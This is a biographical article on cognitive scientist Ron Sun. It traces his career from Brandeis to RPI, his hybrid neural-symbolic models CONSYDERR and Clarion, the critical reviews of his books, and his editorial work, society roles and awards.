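# Ron Sun: career, books and work in cognitive science

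## Where did Ron Sun train and teach?

Ron Sun is a cognitive scientist who builds computer models of the human mind. He took his doctorate in computer science at Brandeis University in Massachusetts, taught at the University of Alabama and the University of Missouri, and became professor of cognitive science at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) in Troy, New York. His best-known work is Clarion, a model that combines intuitive and deliberate thinking, which he has developed for three decades. He started in computer science and moved towards psychology through the problem of making machines reason sensibly about everyday matters, which occupied many AI researchers when he was a student.

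### Rules, networks and the mind

In the 1980s, programmers usually made computers reason by giving them rules. A rule pairs conditions with a conclusion. For example, if a region is warm and flat and has plenty of fresh water, then farmers can grow rice there. The program stores facts and rules as symbols, finds the rules whose conditions all hold, and adds their conclusions to its facts. This approach, called symbolic AI, had some early successes, and psychologists also built theories of learning, problem solving and memory around rules and symbols.

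Such programs were brittle. They worked within their rules and failed abruptly outside them. Sun (1991), in *Connectionist Models of Rule-Based Reasoning*, used an example from conversations that the cognitive scientist Allan Collins had recorded. Asked whether rice might grow in Florida, a person guessed that it could if there was enough fresh water, because the area was big, warm and flat. The speaker reached this reasonable, hedged answer without knowing about the water. A strict rule would have given no answer because one of its conditions was missing. Sun listed eight aspects of reasoning that a brittle system could not handle together, including vague information, questions that no rule covers, and conflicting rules.

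A connectionist model, or neural network, instead consists of many simple units with links between them. Each unit has a level of activation, which is a number, and each link has a weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its link, adds up the results and passes on the total. In a localist network, one unit stands for one concept, such as "rice". In a distributed network, a concept is a pattern across many units, and similar concepts share many units, so what holds for one partly carries over to the other.

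Sun (1992), in *Fuzzy Evidential Logic*, gave a method for writing a rule as a weighted sum. Every condition gets a weight, the weights total at most 1, and an unknown condition counts as 0. Suppose, for illustration, that warmth has a weight of 0.4, flat land 0.2 and fresh water 0.4. A region that is certainly warm and flat but has an unknown water supply then scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, a tentative yes. If every value must be 0 or 1, the weights total exactly 1, and the unit responds only when the sum reaches 1, the rule becomes strict again and a single missing condition blocks the conclusion.

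Around 1990, supporters of symbolic systems and of neural networks disagreed over whether networks added anything to the study of reasoning. Researchers had already built networks that followed rules. David Touretzky and Geoffrey Hinton's 1985 network had separate modules for rules, facts and working memory, and a competition decided which matching rule would fire. Sun pointed out that it was equivalent to a simple symbolic program that applied one rule after another. This suggested that a network was only an "implementation" of a symbolic system, a different way to carry out the same reasoning. Sun accepted this about most networks of the time but not about networks in general. He argued that a network combining rules with similarity could weigh evidence and give approximate answers as people do, and would therefore model commonsense reasoning better than its symbolic counterpart. Sun was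 a party to the dispute, and he did not claim to have solved the brittleness problem completely.

Sun's own position drew on both sides. He worked on hybrid models, which combine symbolic rules with neural networks and are now often called neurosymbolic. Sun, Peterson and Merrill (1996), in *Bottom-up Skill Learning in Reactive Sequential Decision Tasks*, explained why an artificial agent might need both. A network that learns by trial and error becomes good at the situations it has practised and minor variations on them, but its skill may be too specific to transfer to new ones. Rules are general and crisp. They help an agent explore unfamiliar situations, and the agent can pass them on to others. But they represent graded, uncertain or inconsistent knowledge badly, and networks handle it better.

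Psychology has a similar division between explicit and implicit processes. Explicit processes, such as working out a tax bill, are ones a person can state and reason about. Implicit processes, such as keeping a bicycle upright, are hard to put into words. Sun and colleagues drew on experiments from the 1980s, including work by Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent, in which people became skilled at a task without first receiving explicit knowledge about it. Dual-process theory holds that the mind runs implicit and explicit processes side by side. Clarion connects this theory to the older argument about AI by combining two rival ways of programming a computer in one model of the mind. *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (2024) describes the model's explicit level as symbolic and its implicit level as neural.

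Clarion is a cognitive architecture, a computer model of the mind's fixed structure that is meant to cover many mental abilities at once. Someone modeling a single task, such as learning to steer through a maze, can choose whatever assumptions make the model fit, but an architecture has to use the same mechanisms of memory, learning and decision for mazes, reasoning and everything else it covers. Sun's aims are to understand human cognition better in various domains and to produce more unified models of it. The work involves psychological experiments as well as programming, which is a good part of why his career did not stay in computer science departments.

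### From Brandeis to Rensselaer

Sun was in the computer science department at Brandeis when he wrote the 1991 paper that won an award from the Cognitive Science Society. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists David Waltz as his doctoral adviser. Sun and Waltz also worked together on how a network could learn new rules. The award-winning paper does not address that problem, but cites their joint publication from the same year.

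Sun cited his doctoral thesis as a 1991 work, but a 2004 biographical note in the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* dates his PhD to 1992. Both may be correct, since universities often confer a degree some months after the candidate finishes the thesis. The note starts with Brandeis and lists no earlier degree, and Sun's homepage lists no degrees.

In 1992 Sun was at Honeywell SSDC in Minneapolis, a unit of the engineering and technology company, according to the address on his paper *Fuzzy Evidential Logic*. The paper is about how people reason about causes when their knowledge is inexact, and it refers readers to his 1991 work for several of its proofs. The address doesn't show what post he held at Honeywell or how long he stayed.

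He then returned to university life at Alabama, in Tuscaloosa, sometime between 1992 and 1996, and probably before 1996. That year, he and two colleagues presented an early version of Clarion, in which an agent learns a skill by practice and only afterwards draws explicit rules from it. They gave the university as their address, with a computer science e-mail account for Sun, and cited work that he and Todd Peterson had published in 1995. Peterson received his doctorate from Alabama in 1998 and is the earliest of Sun's students listed by the Mathematics Genealogy Project.

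Sun may also have spent time at the NEC Research Institute, an industrial laboratory in Princeton, New Jersey, but this is harder to confirm. An index record lists NEC as the institution for Sun and Peterson (1998), *Autonomous learning of sequential tasks*, which described experiments with Clarion. C. Lee Giles, who edited a book with Sun two years later, worked at NEC, so a visit is plausible. But an index entry can be wrong, and neither the JASSS note nor Sun's homepage mentions a post there. It is safer to treat NEC as an affiliation on one article than as a stage of his career.

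Sun must have arrived at the University of Missouri in Columbia by late 2000, the first firm date for his time there. Sun and Giles (2000) signed the preface to *Sequence Learning* that November, and the book's list of contributors places him in the university's department of computer engineering and computer science (CECS). At Missouri he was James C. Dowell Professor of Engineering as well as Professor of Computer Science, but the year he took up the Dowell chair is uncertain.

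Sun had an engineering title, but by then he was writing mostly for readers outside engineering. In March 2001 Sun (2001), in *new papers on cognitive models available*, told colleagues on a mailing list about five articles, and signed the notice with his address in the engineering building at Missouri. One article had appeared in an engineering journal, the *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks*, and the other four were in *Cognitive Science*, *Cognitive Systems Research*, *Consciousness and Cognition* and *Philosophical Psychology*. Two of them examined what computational difference might lie behind the difference between conscious and unconscious processes. Another compared Clarion's performance in navigating a simulated minefield with that of human subjects. The test of a model in that kind of work is whether it matches what people do, so performing the task well is not enough.

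The move to RPI put Sun in a department that matched his research. He was very likely there by 2003, when RPI's Department of Cognitive Science issued a detailed specification of Clarion as a technical report, which is listed in the Clarion project's *clarion publications*. A note accompanying his 2004 JASSS article with Isaac Naveh gave his titles as Professor of Cognitive Science at Rensselaer and Professor of Computer Science at Missouri, with a postal address in Troy. He may have held both posts partly because he was still working with Missouri students. Naveh was studying for a master's degree there, and two of Sun's doctoral students, Xi Zhang and Dehu Qi, received Missouri doctorates in 2004 and 2005, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project. It is unclear when Sun gave up the Missouri post.

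The same database lists one doctoral student of Sun's at RPI, Nick Wilson, who graduated in 2012. That brings the total to four, almost certainly fewer than he has trained. The database relies on submissions, and the Clarion project's page lists 26 people besides Sun, including all four students. That page does not give their roles, and some were certainly colleagues, such as Selmer Bringsjord, a professor in the RPI department, so it cannot be used to count Sun's doctoral students. In April 2024, RPI's page of doctoral students listed a later student, Adan Gomez, as working on cognitive architectures under Sun.

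The subjects of Sun's papers with these students follow the same path as his appointments. With Peterson he studied how agents learn sequences of decisions. With Qi he worked on teams of software agents that cooperate by bidding, and on the travelling salesman problem, a classic computer science exercise in finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. His papers with Zhang are closer to psychology and use Clarion to account for human data on reasoning and on a letter-counting task. By the time he worked with Wilson, the topics were personality, emotion and how stress makes people perform worse. Learning from reward and rule extraction, both techniques from the early papers, remained part of Clarion, but Sun now used them in a theory of human beings.

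### His position at RPI since 2024

Papers from 2024 still give Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) as Sun's address, and an undated Clarion team page describes him as a professor in RPI's Department of Cognitive Science. RPI's own more recent lists differ. In December 2025, its *Cognitive Science* directory page had 19 names, from lecturers to full professors, but not Sun's. That absence would be weak evidence on its own, because James Hendler was also missing from the page, yet six months later the department listed him as its acting head.

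The department's June 2026 page, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Cognitive Science Faculty*, is harder to discount because it has separate headings for faculty, affiliated faculty and emeritus professors, and Sun appears under none of them. Neither list explains his absence. He may have retired, moved or changed his status in some other way, but without a statement from him or the institute, there is no good reason to favor one explanation. He has continued to publish, and lists a 2025 article on cognitive architectures and large language models, the neural networks that produce text, as well as a further paper on Clarion in press.

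## How did his research grow from commonsense reasoning into a model of the mind?

Sun wrote three books alone, and each covers more of the mind than the one before. *Integrating Rules and Connectionism for Robust Commonsense Reasoning* (1994) is about everyday reasoning. *Duality of the Mind* (2002) is mainly about how people learn skills, and *Anatomy of the Mind* (2016) extends the same model to motivation, emotion and social behavior. In all three, Sun pairs explicit rules with a distributed neural network.

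### Reasoning by resemblance

The first book grew out of Sun's doctoral work on the brittleness of rule-based programs. In the question about rice in Florida, a rule applied but one of its conditions was unknown. In other cases, a program has no rule that applies. In another of Allan Collins's recorded conversations, somebody asked whether the Chaco, a large plain in South America, was cattle country, and the other person replied that it was like western Texas, "so in some sense I guess it's cattle country."

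In his 1991 paper, Sun argued that people reach such answers by combining rules with similarity. He thought this could explain seven of his eight aspects of brittleness, and he treated the eighth, learning new rules, as a separate problem. He developed the claim at length in his 1994 book, arguing that a network with two kinds of representation could handle partial information, the lack of an exact match and the inheritance of properties within one framework, and so reason more robustly than rules alone.

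His model, CONSYDERR, consists of two networks. In the upper one, each concept has a single unit, and a weighted link from one unit to another represents a rule. In the lower one, each concept is a set of features, such as altitude, rainfall, vegetation and terrain, and similar concepts share many feature units. Links between the networks connect each concept to its features. The lower network also contains a copy of each rule, spread over the features of the concepts involved.

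The model works in a fixed cycle of three phases. Suppose it has a rule that western Texas is cattle country but no rule about the Chaco. A question about the Chaco activates that concept's unit in the upper network. In the top-down phase, activation flows from this unit to the Chaco's features in the lower network. Western Texas shares many of these features, so its pattern becomes partly active too. In the settling phase, both networks apply their rules at the same time. The rule has no effect in the upper network because the unit for western Texas is still inactive there, but in the lower network the partly active pattern for western Texas partly activates the features of cattle country. In the bottom-up phase, activation flows from those features to the "cattle country" unit in the upper network, which gives the answer. Each upper unit keeps the larger of its own activation and the activation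 arriving from its features, so a weak resemblance cannot reduce the activation of a conclusion that a rule has already produced.

Sun expressed the strength of the conclusion as a product:

conclusion = rule strength × activation of "Chaco" × similarity of the Chaco to western Texas

The similarity is the number of features the two places share, divided by the number of features the Chaco has, and multiplied by a parameter ρ between 0 and 1. In a made-up example, each place has ten features, eight of them shared, and ρ is 0.9, so the similarity is 0.9 × 8/10 = 0.72. If the rule has a strength of 0.9 and "Chaco" has an activation of 1, the conclusion comes to 0.9 × 1 × 0.72, or about 0.65, a reasonable equivalent of "I guess". When ρ is 0, the similarity is also 0 and the model uses only the strict rules. Raising ρ lets the model rely more on similarity.

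The lower network can also help when rules conflict. In one of Sun's examples, a buyer has a rule to get a utility vehicle for cargo and another to get a passenger vehicle for passengers, but needs to carry both. Together, the rules activate the features of both types. A van has all of these features, so its unit becomes the most active.

Sun tested how these pieces worked together in a system of about 200 nodes that reasoned about geography. Its rules and features came from encyclopedias and other reference books, so the system did not have to discover them. A separate module, which Sun regarded as an add-on to CONSYDERR, used "context rules" to pick out the relevant features for each subject. For example, the Chaco resembles western Texas in ways that matter for cattle, but a question about language or government would call for a different comparison. In a footnote, Sun described his aim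 as a simple model that dealt effectively with some important aspects of brittleness, not a complete solution.

Richard Cooper, a psychologist at University College London, gave the book a mixed review. He saw promise in the coupled networks and recommended the early chapters, but felt that Sun oversold the system. He objected to Sun's Fuzzy Evidential Logic, which replaces true and false with degrees of truth, because he could not see what it would mean for something to be "necessarily" true to degree 0.1. He also disliked how Sun applied a general rule to particular people. A unit's exact activation identified the person, so 0.41 might stand for John and 0.42 for Mary. Those numbers are unrelated to John's or Mary's features, which is odd in a model that relies on features to capture meaning.

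### Learning a skill before its rules

Clarion addressed the question of where new rules come from, which Sun had set aside in 1991. The name stands for Connectionist Learning with Adaptive Rule Induction ON-line. Most psychological models of skill learning at the time were top-down. In these models, a learner first acquires explicit facts and instructions, then turns them into a fluent skill through practice. John Anderson, the psychologist behind the rival cognitive architecture ACT-R, had given an influential account of this kind in 1982. Sun, Merrill and Peterson (1998), in *A Bottom-Up Model of Skill Learning*, argued that people can also learn in the opposite direction. They pointed to a 1989 experiment by Stanley and colleagues in which people's explicit knowledge of a task grew along with their skill but lagged behind it.

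Clarion's lower level learns by trial and error through Q-learning, a standard method for learning from reward. A neural network estimates Q(x, a), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation x and chooses well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. After acting, the agent compares its old estimate with a new one, r + γ max Q(y, b), where r is the reward it has just received, y is the new situation, b stands for any action available there, and γ is the discount on future reward.

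Suppose the agent valued a left turn at 0.5. The turn brings no immediate reward but leads to a place where the best action has a value of 0.8. With γ at 0.9, the new estimate is 0.72. This is 0.22 higher than the old estimate, so the network adjusts its weights to narrow the gap. Over many attempts, the value of reaching a distant goal spreads back to the early moves that lead there.

The agent uses the same difference to decide when to form an explicit rule. If the difference exceeds a threshold and no existing rule covers the case, the agent adds a rule to the upper level that prescribes this action in exactly this situation. Such a rule is usually too narrow, so the agent counts the rule's successes and failures and tries to improve it. It estimates a success rate as (successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2). For example, a rule with eight successes and two failures scores 9/12, or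 0.75. If the same action has succeeded 30 times and failed 30 times across all situations, its overall score is 0.5. The base-2 logarithm of 0.75/0.5, about 0.58, measures the rule's advantage.

When this advantage is large enough and a slightly wider condition looks even better, the agent widens the rule, for example from "mine very close on the right" to "mine close or very close on the right". It narrows the condition of a rule that performs poorly, and deletes the rule if it can no longer match any situation. Each change happens in one step, whereas the lower-level network changes gradually. To choose an action, the agent computes a weighted sum of the two levels' scores for each option, then picks one at random, with higher totals more likely to be chosen.

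In the 1996 maze experiments, Sun and colleagues measured how much the rules helped. The simulated agent could sense only what was immediately in front of it and to its left and right. An agent using Q-learning alone made about 15,300 moves over its first 60 trips, averaged across 50 runs. Agents that also extracted rules made between 4,600 and 6,500, and ended with fewer than ten rules on average. Widening and revising the rules slowed learning in three of the four versions tested. But general rules are supposed to help most in unfamiliar surroundings, and the agent was learning a single maze.

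### The minefield experiment

In the 1998 paper, Sun and colleagues compared Clarion with people on a navigation task from the US Naval Research Laboratory. Each person steered a simulated submarine through a minefield, using gauges that showed fuel, the direction and distance of the target, and how close mines were in seven directions. In the standard condition, each attempt had 60 mines in a new random layout and a limit of 200 steps. People trained for five days, with 100 attempts a day.

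The researchers wanted to shift the balance between implicit and explicit learning, so they also trained people under other conditions and adjusted Clarion to match.

| Condition | What people did | Change to Clarion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual task | Steered while listening for words from a given category | Rules much harder to form | The second task had a similar effect on people and model |
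| Verbalization | Explained their thinking during replays of some attempts | Rules easier to form, plus replay of past attempts | Both improved |
| Over-verbalization | Explained their thinking on 15 of 25 attempts | Rules easier still to form | People succeeded 10% of the time, against 33% with ordinary verbalization, and the model reproduced the effect |
| Transfer | Learned with 30 mines, with or without the second task, then moved to 60 | Rules harder to form for the group with the second task | The second task again had a similar effect on both |

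Each experiment compared ten people with ten runs of the model. In the standard, verbalization and dual-task conditions, the model's learning curves correlated with the people's at 0.82 to 0.91.

These are good fits, but the correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two learners that improve steadily will have similar curves. The lack of a significant difference between groups of ten also does not show that the groups are the same. The researchers chose each change to Clarion based on the effect they expected talking or distraction to have, and they acknowledged that they could test the contributions of the two levels only indirectly.

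Making rules easier to form helped the model up to a point and then harmed it, just as talking about the task did with people. The 10% figure understates the harm to people, because one person in the over-verbalization group succeeded 60% of the time and the others only about 3%.

*Duality of the Mind* brought together more than five years of this research. Its main claim is that a general theory of cognition should center on the division between implicit and explicit processes and how they interact. Besides the minefield task, Sun simulated experiments in which people respond to a sequence of signals and gradually pick up its hidden pattern, and others in which they learn to control a system without first knowing its rules. He also used Clarion to discuss consciousness, culture and how symbols get their meaning.

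Bickhard reviewed the book for *Contemporary Psychology* in *Normativity and Mind* (2004). In an extract on Sun's website, he described Clarion as "among the best" hybrid models of learning and problem solving, and welcomed Sun's attention to philosophical questions. Sun chose the extract, so it may not represent the whole review. The publisher also printed praise from Christian Lebiere, who called Sun the foremost proponent of the new hybrid architectures. Lebiere had written a major account of ACT-R with Anderson, which makes his praise more notable than most endorsements.

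In 2005 Sun, Paul Slusarz and Chris Terry published a further account of how implicit and explicit learning interact, in *Psychological Review*. Its main addition was an emphasis on synergy, the idea that using both kinds of knowledge can produce better results than using either alone. Sun still cited the article for this point almost twenty years later, in *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*

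### From skills to the whole mind

The 1998 version of Clarion treated skills as implicit and factual knowledge as explicit. Sun later separated the distinction between skills and facts from the one between implicit and explicit knowledge, because people can describe some of what they know about a skill and can have factual associations that they cannot easily explain. In the mature model, the action-centered subsystem handles skills and the non-action-centered subsystem handles general knowledge, and each has an explicit and an implicit level.

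Clarion has two more subsystems with the same division into levels. The motivational subsystem contains drives, such as hunger or the wish to belong, and the goals that serve them. The metacognitive subsystem monitors and adjusts the rest of the model. As *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* explains, a situation first activates drives, and the metacognitive subsystem then selects a goal that would satisfy them. The action-centered subsystem chooses an action that suits the goal and the situation.

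Clarion's way of representing concepts comes from CONSYDERR. A "chunk" links one unit for the concept at the explicit level to units for its features at the implicit level. Activation can therefore pass between concepts that share features, as it did in CONSYDERR from the Chaco to western Texas.

Sun's main claim in *Anatomy of the Mind* is that this one framework can account for a wide variety of psychological phenomena. He supported it with simulations of reasoning, personality, moral judgment, emotion and groups. In one simulation, members of a tribe survived better when they put part of their resources into a common store than when each used only their own.

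Ronaldo Vigo, a psychologist at Ohio University, gave the book a long and often critical review in *Musings on the utility and challenges of cognitive unification* (2018). Its praise warrants some caution because it appeared in *Cognitive Systems Research*, the journal Sun co-founded. Vigo had his own mathematical theory of how people learn concepts, and he warned readers that this background might bias him.

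Vigo's main worry was about free parameters, the numbers a modeler can adjust to make a model fit the data. A model with enough of them can match almost any result, so a good fit is weak evidence that the model is right. He wanted to see simulations that failed when they started from assumptions that Clarion rejects. Sun had argued in the book that Clarion did not have too many parameters compared with other models. Vigo replied that this missed the point, and he was right, because having fewer parameters than a rival does not show that a model could have failed the test. In the minefield study, for example, the researchers could raise or lower the threshold for forming rules to suit each condition.

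Vigo also complained that Sun treated earlier experiments as settled facts, although psychologists have had trouble repeating many published results. He found that most of the psychological "laws" Sun derived from Clarion, such as that people avoid risk, were loose statements with no precise predictions. Because Sun had left the technical details for a later volume, Vigo said he did not know whether Clarion accounted for the experiments in the book. He still called the book an important contribution and highly recommended it, and he knew of no other that used a cognitive architecture to bring together so many areas of psychology.

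Another critic, Zhang (2011), compared Clarion with ACT-R in *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings*, a book chapter on computer models of memory that he posted online in February 2026. He preferred Clarion's account of learning because ACT-R did not explain how explicit knowledge could grow out of practice. But he observed that Clarion had simulated fewer human behaviors and mental processes than ACT-R. He also thought Sun had yet to show that linking symbols to a neural network made a system's use of its knowledge robust and flexible.

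In 2024, Sun said that Clarion "has been well validated against psychological data, findings, and theories." This does not necessarily contradict Zhang, because a model can cover fewer tasks and still fit them well. Zhang's comparison is also out of date, since it predates *Anatomy of the Mind* and much of the work on personality, emotion and moral judgment.

But Sun supported his statement with his own books of 2002 and 2016, and most of the simulations in them come from his group. The later book compares Clarion with ACT-R, mainly to point out that ACT-R lacks a clear division between implicit and explicit processes. As Vigo noted, the comparison leaves out how well each architecture explains the classic experimental findings. Clarion can reproduce a wide range of human results, but it is still unclear whether it explains them better than rival architectures do.

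## What did he do as an editor and organiser, and how was he honoured?

Sun also spent much of his career bringing together people who could judge and extend models like Clarion. From 1992 he organized workshops, several of which led to books, and in 1999 he helped found a journal. The early projects aimed to combine rules with neural networks, and the later ones to connect psychology with the social sciences.

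### Cognitive Systems Research

Sun founded the journal *Cognitive Systems Research* with Vasant Honavar, a computer scientist, and Gregg Oden, a psychologist, and the three were joint editors-in-chief. The first issue came out in December 1999. Their opening editorial was titled "Integration of cognitive systems across disciplinary boundaries". Sun's own work crossed those boundaries, using methods from AI and data from psychology and raising questions for philosophers, but each discipline had its own journals.

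The first issue mixed disciplines, as dblp's *Cognitive Systems Research, Volume 1* shows. The philosopher Andy Clark wrote about how brain, body and world work together. Psychologists wrote one article arguing against the idea that the mind stores meaning as propositions, and another on AutoTutor, a computer simulation of a human tutor. Mark Bickhard, who later praised *Duality of the Mind*, wrote for the second issue.

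Today the editors of *Cognitive Systems Research* look for work on human-level cognition in people or machines. They consider an experimental study only if it includes a theoretical analysis or a computer model, and they reject papers on pure machine learning, such as a new variant of a classifier, that have no connection to cognition. Two special issues a year are about brain-inspired architectures and the goal of building a computer equivalent of the human mind. The founders may have applied different rules.

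The founders edited *Cognitive Systems Research* until 2014, according to the journal's Wikipedia article, which names Serge Thill and Mog Stapleton as the current editors. An older copy of the article lists Péter Érdi of Kalamazoo College as editor around 2020. The newer version dates from 2021 or later, so the editors may have changed again.

Sun published at least five of his own research articles in the journal between 2001 and 2014. Editors often do this, and someone else may have handled the reviews, but acceptance there is a weaker endorsement of his work than acceptance elsewhere.

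### Books on hybrid models

Sun's first edited books were about a question from his student days, how to combine rules with neural networks. He co-chaired a workshop on it in San Jose in 1992. Two years later, *Computational Architectures Integrating Neural and Symbolic Processes*, which he edited with Lawrence Bookman, grouped the competing designs as localist, distributed or a combination of the two. The editors wanted to compare the systems' strengths and weaknesses and explain why each worked. The combined designs included Sun's own two-level model, Bookman's program for understanding text, and a system for analyzing ballistic signals by Charles Lin and James Hendler, later a colleague of Sun's at RPI. Honavar wrote one of the two closing commentaries, five years before he and Sun started the journal.

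Sun edited *Connectionist-Symbolic Integration* (1997) with Frédéric Alexandre. The book had almost the same title as a 1995 workshop in Montreal. The next collection, *Hybrid Neural Systems* (Wermter and Sun, 2000), came from a meeting in Denver in December 1998, where researchers presented 27 papers. It contains the best of those papers, published after two rounds of revision.

Their opening chapter sorts hybrid systems by how the symbolic and neural parts fit together. A "unified" system is entirely a neural network, but an observer can interpret some of its units or links as symbols. A "transformation" system converts knowledge from one form to the other, for example by extracting if-then rules from a trained network. A "modular" system has symbolic and neural parts that work together, and these can be more or less closely connected:

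- In a loosely coupled system, the parts take turns. A network might clean up the input and then pass it to a rule-based program.
- In a tightly coupled system, the parts share data and can influence each other before either has finished. Wermter and Sun described Clarion as a system that couples the two kinds of representation in this way.
- In a fully integrated system, the parts have the same interface and may even have links between individual nodes. CONSYDERR is an example.

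Wermter and Sun also described a disagreement over whether to build systems entirely from neural components. Some researchers wanted to build even symbolic reasoning this way, so that each higher level of description would rest on a lower one. Others were willing to mix symbolic and neural parts, arguing that neural models were not yet advanced enough and that working out every neural detail could distract from more important questions, such as how the two kinds of processing help each other. Wermter and Sun thought purely neural systems were more attractive for neuroscience, but saw mixing as a practical way to build large systems. Neural networks have since become far larger and more capable, which weakens the practical argument for mixing but does not settle which design is the better model of a person.

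*Sequence Learning* (2000), Sun's book with Giles, followed a 1999 workshop in Stockholm. It dealt with tasks that unfold step by step, such as predicting the next item in a series, recognizing a pattern over time or choosing a series of actions, as Clarion did in the maze and the minefield. Sun returned to the subject in 2018, when he helped organize a special issue of *Neural Networks* on deep reinforcement learning, which combines learning from reward with many-layered networks.

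### From single minds to societies

Sun's interest was already widening from single agents to groups. He organized meetings on the subject in Beijing in 2001 and Acapulco in 2003, and in 2006 he published the collection *Cognition and Multi-Agent Interaction*. It brought together two kinds of research that had developed largely separately. Researchers who built cognitive architectures modeled one person at a time in great detail, while social scientists simulated whole populations, usually with agents that followed a few simple rules. Sun proposed giving the agents in social simulations more realistic minds, an approach he calls "cognitive social simulation" and uses to study how social phenomena depend on individual cognition.

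His 2004 article with Isaac Naveh, for example, built on an experiment by Kathleen Carley and colleagues in which an organization had to decide whether an aircraft on a radar screen was friendly, neutral or hostile. Each member saw only part of the information, either the same part as the others or a different one. Teams decided by majority vote, while in hierarchies a supervisor decided after receiving the members' recommendations. People did better in teams than in hierarchies, and better when they saw different parts of the information.

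Earlier simulations of this task had used simpler agents. Sun and Naveh replaced them with Clarion agents, which learned the task through practice, and found the same pattern as in the human data. They could then change how the individual agents learned and see how this affected the organization's performance. But Vigo's worry about adjustable numbers applies here too.

*The Cambridge Handbook of Computational Psychology* (2008) covered computer models of the mind much more broadly. Some chapters explained rival approaches, including neural networks, models based on logic, and Bayesian models, which treat thinking as reasoning with probabilities. Others applied such models to subjects like memory, decision-making and language. Sun wrote the introduction and a chapter on cognitive social simulation, a newer interest of his that was much less established than the book's other subjects.

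He took the proposal further in *Grounding Social Sciences in Cognitive Sciences* (2012), which followed a workshop in Portland, Oregon, two years earlier. Social scientists have to make assumptions about how people think. An economist might assume, for example, that shoppers compare every option and choose the best. Sun proposed basing such assumptions on what cognitive scientists have learned about the mind. The book's contributors considered what this could mean for the study of culture, politics, religion and economics.

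The French sociologist Émile Durkheim had objected to this kind of project in 1895. He argued that laws, customs and other social facts exist before a person is born and constrain what that person does. He concluded that sociologists should explain social facts by other social facts, and that any direct psychological explanation of them must be wrong.

Sun argues that levels of explanation are connected. In a 2005 article with two colleagues, he pointed out that physical scientists explain causes at one level by simpler causes at a more detailed level. He proposed a similar hierarchy that runs from societies to individual behavior, mental mechanisms and the brain. On this view, a sociologist can still study institutions in their own terms, while a model of the mind helps explain why those institutions work as they do.

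One of Sun's studies suggests that detailed models of the mind help with some social questions more than others. In 2006 he and Naveh rebuilt a model of academic publishing by the sociologist Nigel Gilbert, using Clarion agents as the scientists. Changing the agents' cognitive settings could change the total number of articles, but generally not their distribution among authors. A researcher might therefore need a detailed model of the mind to study total output, but may not need one just to explain the distribution.

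The two-volume *Cambridge Handbook of Computational Cognitive Sciences* (2023) succeeded the 2008 handbook. Like the earlier book, it starts with general approaches to modeling and then turns to particular mental abilities and fields of research. The new title replaces "psychology" with "cognitive sciences", a broader term that also covers subjects such as linguistics and AI. Sun began in one part of this larger field, the modeling of individual minds.

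### Conferences and societies

Sun was general chair and program chair of the Cognitive Science Society's 2006 conference in Vancouver, and served on the society's governing board. In August 2007 he was program chair of the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks (IJCNN) in Orlando, which Jennie Si chaired.

He then held several posts at the International Neural Network Society (INNS), whose flagship conference is IJCNN. He was chair of the awards committee when he asked members, in *Reminder*, for award nominations by April 2009. He was president-elect by the time Perlovsky, who succeeded him as committee chair, announced the 2010 winners. He served as president from January 2011 to December 2012.

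During Sun's presidency, the INNS launched a magazine, *Natural Intelligence*, in 2011. In the first issue, Sun wrote that it would be more educational and appeal to a wider readership than the society's journal, *Neural Networks*. The magazine's editor, Soo-Young Lee, explained that neuroscientists and cognitive scientists found it hard to work together because their methods were very different. Sun had tried to address a similar problem with *Cognitive Systems Research*. The magazine's first article, by Sébastien Hélie and Sun, used Clarion to explain creative problem solving.

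Sun also wanted INNS to be more international and to cover more subjects. He described new regional chapters, plans for a winter conference, and changes to IJCNN that included day-long symposia and the option to submit only an abstract. His message is good evidence of his priorities but not of how well the plans worked, because it came out before his first year was over.

### Awards and fellowships

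Sun received his first major honor in 1991, when the Cognitive Science Society gave him the David Marr Award for his paper on combining rules with neural networks. The award goes to the best student paper at the society's annual conference.

INNS gave him the Hebb Award in 2008 for his research on how people learn skills. The award, one of three that INNS gives for lifetime contributions, recognizes research in biological learning and comes with a plaque and $1,000.

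The society's officers and award winners overlap. INNS's *Presidents of the International Neural Network Society* lists Wang as president in 2006 and Shun-ichi Amari, who won an INNS award in 2010, as president in 1993. Sun had been program chair of IJCNN the year before his award. The overlap does not mean the winners were undeserving, and Amari is one of the pioneers of neural network theory. But the Hebb Award came from people who already knew Sun well, so it is weaker evidence of his reputation outside their field.

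In 2013 Sun received a Leadership and Vision award from the president of INNS, just after his own term as president. The award is not one of the society's regular categories, and may have been given to thank him for his service.

He also became a fellow of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) for "contributions to cognitive architectures and computations". He was one of 297 new fellows, according to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Cognitive Scientist and Rensselaer Professor Ron Sun Named Fellow of IEEE* (2013).

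Sun is also a fellow of the Association for Psychological Science (APS). He probably became one after April 2013, because RPI's announcement of his IEEE fellowship mentioned the Marr and Hebb awards but not APS. APS awards fellowships for sustained, outstanding contributions to psychology and considers only members with at least ten years of work after the doctorate. The fellowship is good evidence that psychologists valued the work of Sun, who trained in computer science, as a contribution to their field.

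## What has he written about artificial minds and today's AI?

Sun's writing on artificial minds uses Clarion's distinction between explicit processes, which a person can state, and implicit ones. In the late 1990s he used it to explain consciousness. He later wrote about moral judgment and about machines as partners for people, focusing mainly on motives. Since 2024 he has argued that large language models (LLMs) resemble only the implicit part of a mind.

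### Consciousness

In *Learning, Action and Consciousness* (1997) and *Accounting for the Computational Basis of Consciousness* (1999), Sun asked what difference in mechanism could separate conscious from unconscious processes, and proposed a difference in representation. At Clarion's explicit level, a single unit stands for a concept, so other processes can pick it out, name it and reason with it. They cannot do this with the distributed patterns of the implicit level, so a person can use that knowledge but cannot easily inspect it. Sun also suggested that the purpose of consciousness is synergy between the two kinds of knowledge.

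In the 2024 position paper *Dual-Process Theories, Cognitive Architectures, and Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Models*, Sun still linked the two levels to different degrees of accessibility and so to different amounts of conscious awareness.

A standard objection is that this explains access to knowledge but not experience. A tax program stores everything as explicit symbols that it can look up and combine, yet few people think it feels anything. The philosopher David Chalmers uses the term "hard problem" for the question of why any such process comes with experience.

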